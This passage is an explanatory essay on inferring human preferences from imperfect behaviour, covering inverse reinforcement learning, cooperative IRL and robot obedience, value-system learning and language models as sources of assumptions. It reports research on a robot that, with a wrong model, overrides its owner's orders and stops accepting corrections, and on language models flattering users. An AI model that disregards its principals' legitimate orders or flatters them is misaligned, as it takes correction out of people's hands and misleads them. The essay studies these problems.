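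Averaged over 12 simulated people, learning the planner from tasks with known goals earned 90 percent of the possible reward, and learning it from a near-rational starting point earned 86 percent. Assuming perfect planning earned 67 percent, and assuming a tendency towards better moves earned 80 percent. Learning the bias therefore helped, but neural networks plan imprecisely, and this lost more reward than the flexibility gained. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning formula recovered 98 percent of the reward, while the learned planners recovered a little under 90. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, programs would need some knowledge of human biases as well as data.

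The imprecision may have become less of a problem since 2019, but the assumptions are harder to improve. People probably plan differently in different tasks, because they have special rules of thumb for familiar ones. Someone also has to tell the program what people want in some tasks before it can learn their biases. That seems easy for a maze or a chess game, but it would help less with the smoker, because an account of how she plays chess may not apply to how she handles a craving.

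### Someone who is still finding out

All these programs assume that people know what they like, even if they pursue it badly. Someone who has just joined a film service may watch documentaries for a week before discovering that they prefer thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a program can infer while the person is still learning what they like.

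One kind of learner is a person who gets better at choosing, so that the average amount lost by not picking the best option shrinks towards zero. The program can then find the person's favourite by predicting that the last option they chose is the best one. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the program's total loss is at most one point more than the person's.

But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the program can't reliably learn anything else about such a person. Suppose a viewer picks a thriller every time. She may like only thrillers or like every kind of film equally, and either way she makes no mistakes. No estimate can be close to both possibilities, so however long the program observes her, its average error in at least one case must be at least half the distance between them. This matters if the thrillers run out, because the program has no basis for deciding whether to offer her a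 comedy.

The other kind of learner keeps making mistakes in a regular pattern. The viewer estimates how much she likes each kind of film, and picks each kind with a probability that grows exponentially with her current estimate. Her estimates approach the truth over time, so the program can infer her preferences by counting her choices and taking logarithms. If she picks thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and documentaries 10 percent, thrillers lead comedies by log(60/30) = 0.69 and comedies lead documentaries by log(30/10) = 1.10, in units set by how random her choices are. If she learns fast enough, the average error of this method shrinks towards zero.

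The program learns from the films a viewer likes less but still chooses. If she slightly prefers thrillers and sensibly watches little else, the program would wrongly infer that she intensely dislikes everything else, and the inferred gap would grow with every thriller she watched. The Bradley-Terry model also depends on mistakes following one exact pattern. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their second learner isn't a realistic model of limited human reasoning, since choosing in exact proportion to such a formula requires very precise estimates.

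### A limit on how badly people do

A weaker assumption says nothing about how people go wrong, only how far. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that several people are pursuing the same goal and that each falls short of the best possible result by at most a stated amount. For person *i* with limit *ε*ᵢ, the program keeps a reward function *R* only if

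(best possible total under *R*) − (person *i*'s total under *R*) ≤ *ε*ᵢ

The method then keeps only the reward functions that pass this test for every person, so another person's behaviour can only remove candidates. Kim and colleagues proved that the remaining reward functions can come close to making the best policy optimal even if nobody in the group performs the task well, as long as their different skills cover the task well enough.

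They tested this on a grid of 400 squares with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each simulated person knew only one shortcut. They measured error by how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward function, with 0 being ideal. The error was 0.39 with one person and 0.04 with 20. With a standard method, which assumes that people tend to choose better actions, the error only fell from 0.56 to 0.55, because the method gave high rewards to whatever people did often, and most people walked past most of the shortcuts.

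A reward function that gives the same score to everything also passes the test, because nobody can do badly under it. Kim and colleagues therefore chose the candidate under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy, such as moving at random. This further assumes that people do better than the baseline by their own standards, which is hard to dispute in a maze. The assumption also settles the sign of the reward.

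The stated limits matter much more. Suppose the smoker's behaviour falls short by 0.4 if she wants to quit and by nothing if she wants to smoke. A limit of 0.5 leaves both possibilities open, but a limit of 0.1 rules out that she wants to quit. That conclusion comes from whoever set the limit, not from anything the program discovered. When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while watching how well the program performs on test data. This is reasonable where someone can recognise good performance, but for the smoker, that would require already knowing what she wants.

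### How accurate the assumption has to be

No usable model of human behaviour is completely right, so Skalse and Abate ask how much error an inference can tolerate. For three standard models, one that assumes perfect choices and two that assume noisy ones, they work out necessary and sufficient conditions for the inferred reward function to remain accurate when people depart from the model. They also cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues, which found that mistakes about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic. For example, a program that assumes Beth knew the noodle shop was closed will misinterpret her walk.

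Hong and colleagues proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about small errors in the assumed model of a person's behaviour. The discouraging one applies when actions vary continuously, like the position of a joystick. For any set of recorded actions and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose real reward function is so far from the inferred one that the squared distance between them is more than half the largest possible. This person's probabilities differ from the model's only at the exact joystick positions in the recording, which hardly changes their overall behaviour but affects all the data the program learns from.

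Real people are unlikely to differ from a model in just those places. The encouraging result excludes such cases by requiring the probabilities to change smoothly with the reward, in a technical sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead them to switch to vanilla. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × error in the model of the person

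where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds, and the model's error is the average KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour. Because the left side is squared, halving the guaranteed error in the reward requires a model with a quarter of the error. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition, so it can't be taken for granted.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. A program had to infer the pad's location from how people flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed skilled flying put the pad in the wrong place. As the researchers moved the assumed model from a skilled pilot towards the players' actual behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily,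 and small errors in the model never caused large ones in the reward.

This is encouraging for anyone improving a model of human behaviour, but the unknown goal was a single number. Both proofs also assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best when the program has the true model of the person, so they leave open how to choose between the three accounts of the smoker.

### Deferring to the person

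A machine that may be wrong about what someone wants can remain uncertain and let the person correct it. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats a person and a robot as players in a game. They share a goal, which the robot has to learn from the person. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people behave as if nobody were watching, but in the cooperative version they know about the robot and can act to teach it.

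A robot that is uncertain about what a person wants has a reason to follow that person's orders, since each order is evidence about what they want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how long this reason lasts. In its model, a person gives an order at each step, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks the person would really prefer. The paper proves that if the person sometimes gives poor orders, a robot with a correct model of the person can do better than one that always obeys. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

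As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only orders to do what it would have done anyway. A helpful machine should behave this way if its model is right, but a robot with a wrong model becomes confident in a mistake and stops accepting corrections.

Suppose a car's software is designed on the assumption that its owner cares only about time and fuel. The motorway takes 30 minutes and 3 litres, a country road takes 40 minutes and 4 litres, and a farm track takes 50 minutes and 5 litres. The owner orders the country road because it is pretty. No weighting of time and fuel makes the country road better than both alternatives, so the software classifies the order as a slip and the car takes the motorway. The software would treat every later request for the country road the same way.

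In simulations with ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. They concluded that designers should give a robot too many features rather than too few. They also found that a wrong assumption about how random the person's mistakes were didn't change the robot's actions if it picked the reward function that best explained the orders.

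They also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys a few orders unconditionally, and each time checks whether its model could have explained the order as a first instruction. If the model often fails this check, the robot goes on obeying. With ten trial orders, this recovered much of what the robot with missing features would have lost. But the test works only if the missing features show up in the trial period, and they may not if, for example, the car's owner spends the first ten days commuting by motorway.

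The same weakness affects methods that start from a list of human values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) assumes that someone has named the values that matter in a given setting, and that each person gives every value a fixed weight. Its program learns what the values mean in practice and how much weight each person gives them, which makes the result much easier to inspect than a single reward function. But if the list leaves out a value, the program has to attribute choices based on that value to the ones on the list, as the car did.

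A robot that defers to people also needs a rule about which orders to follow. On Monday the smoker tells the robot to lock up her cigarettes whatever she says later, and on Friday she tells it to unlock them. Whether the robot unlocks them or refuses, it has to treat one of her two orders as a mistake. Milli and colleagues avoid this problem because the person in their model has one fixed set of preferences and gives the wrong order only by chance.

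### Putting the assumptions into words

People learn to understand each other without formulas for discounting. When Evans and colleagues asked for written explanations of a walk like Alice's, one person wrote that "the temptation was too much to fight". Explanations like this are common on the internet, in advice columns, novels and arguments about who was to blame, and language models are trained on large amounts of such text. The models may therefore already have learned many of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann concluded people must share.

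If so, nobody would have to write those assumptions down one by one. A language model given a description of the smoker's week would presumably infer that she wants to quit and that the Friday cigarette was a lapse. It could interpret the graduate student's behavior just as sensibly, without anyone choosing between impatience and the planning fallacy in advance. Armstrong suggested that a machine that understood human concepts might need only one further instruction, and language models are the obvious candidates.

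One objection is that a model could perfectly predict what people call a mistake without showing whether they are right. Saying "she had a lapse" is itself behaviour, and the theorem applies to everyone's behaviour taken together as much as to one person's, so adding other people's opinions to the smoker's own answers still doesn't determine what she wants.

This is true, but the theorem shows that somebody has to supply an assumption, not that a program must do without one. "Treat what people would generally call a mistake as a mistake" is such an assumption, and it goes beyond prediction because it specifies how the machine should use its predictions. A language model makes this short rule usable, since developers can state the rule and the model can fill in the thousands of judgements it refers to from its training text.

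The reply seems right to me as far as the theorem is concerned, but it doesn't make the assumption a good one.

People's judgements about mistakes vary between cultures and can change with argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the order of questions can change how someone assesses their own values. People also often overlook their own biases. A developer who relies on common opinion therefore still has to decide whose opinion counts and how to ask for it. The machine will also learn any mistake that nearly everyone makes about what is good for people.

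A language model may also have learned people's judgements without applying them. In Cheng and colleagues' study of flattery, language models often sided with people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. Their training data probably included many such verdicts, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Training on people's approval may have taught the models to answer differently. If so, learning from comparisons can weaken the assumptions that a language model would otherwise supply.

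Developers can try to strengthen those assumptions by training on written principles. The AI company Anthropic has a constitution that sets out how its language model Claude should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. After a model was trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, it almost never misbehaved in a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped. Training on cases resembling the test raised the test score but made no difference in separate audits.

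This suggests that explanations and advice can carry over to new situations better than drilling the right answers does. But it is evidence about how a model behaves, and a model can behave well in a dilemma without being right about what a particular person wants. The effect is also unreliable. Jack Lindsey wrote in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A model might correctly describe the smoker's cigarette as a lapse when asked about it, and still order her another packet when its task is to keep her satisfied.
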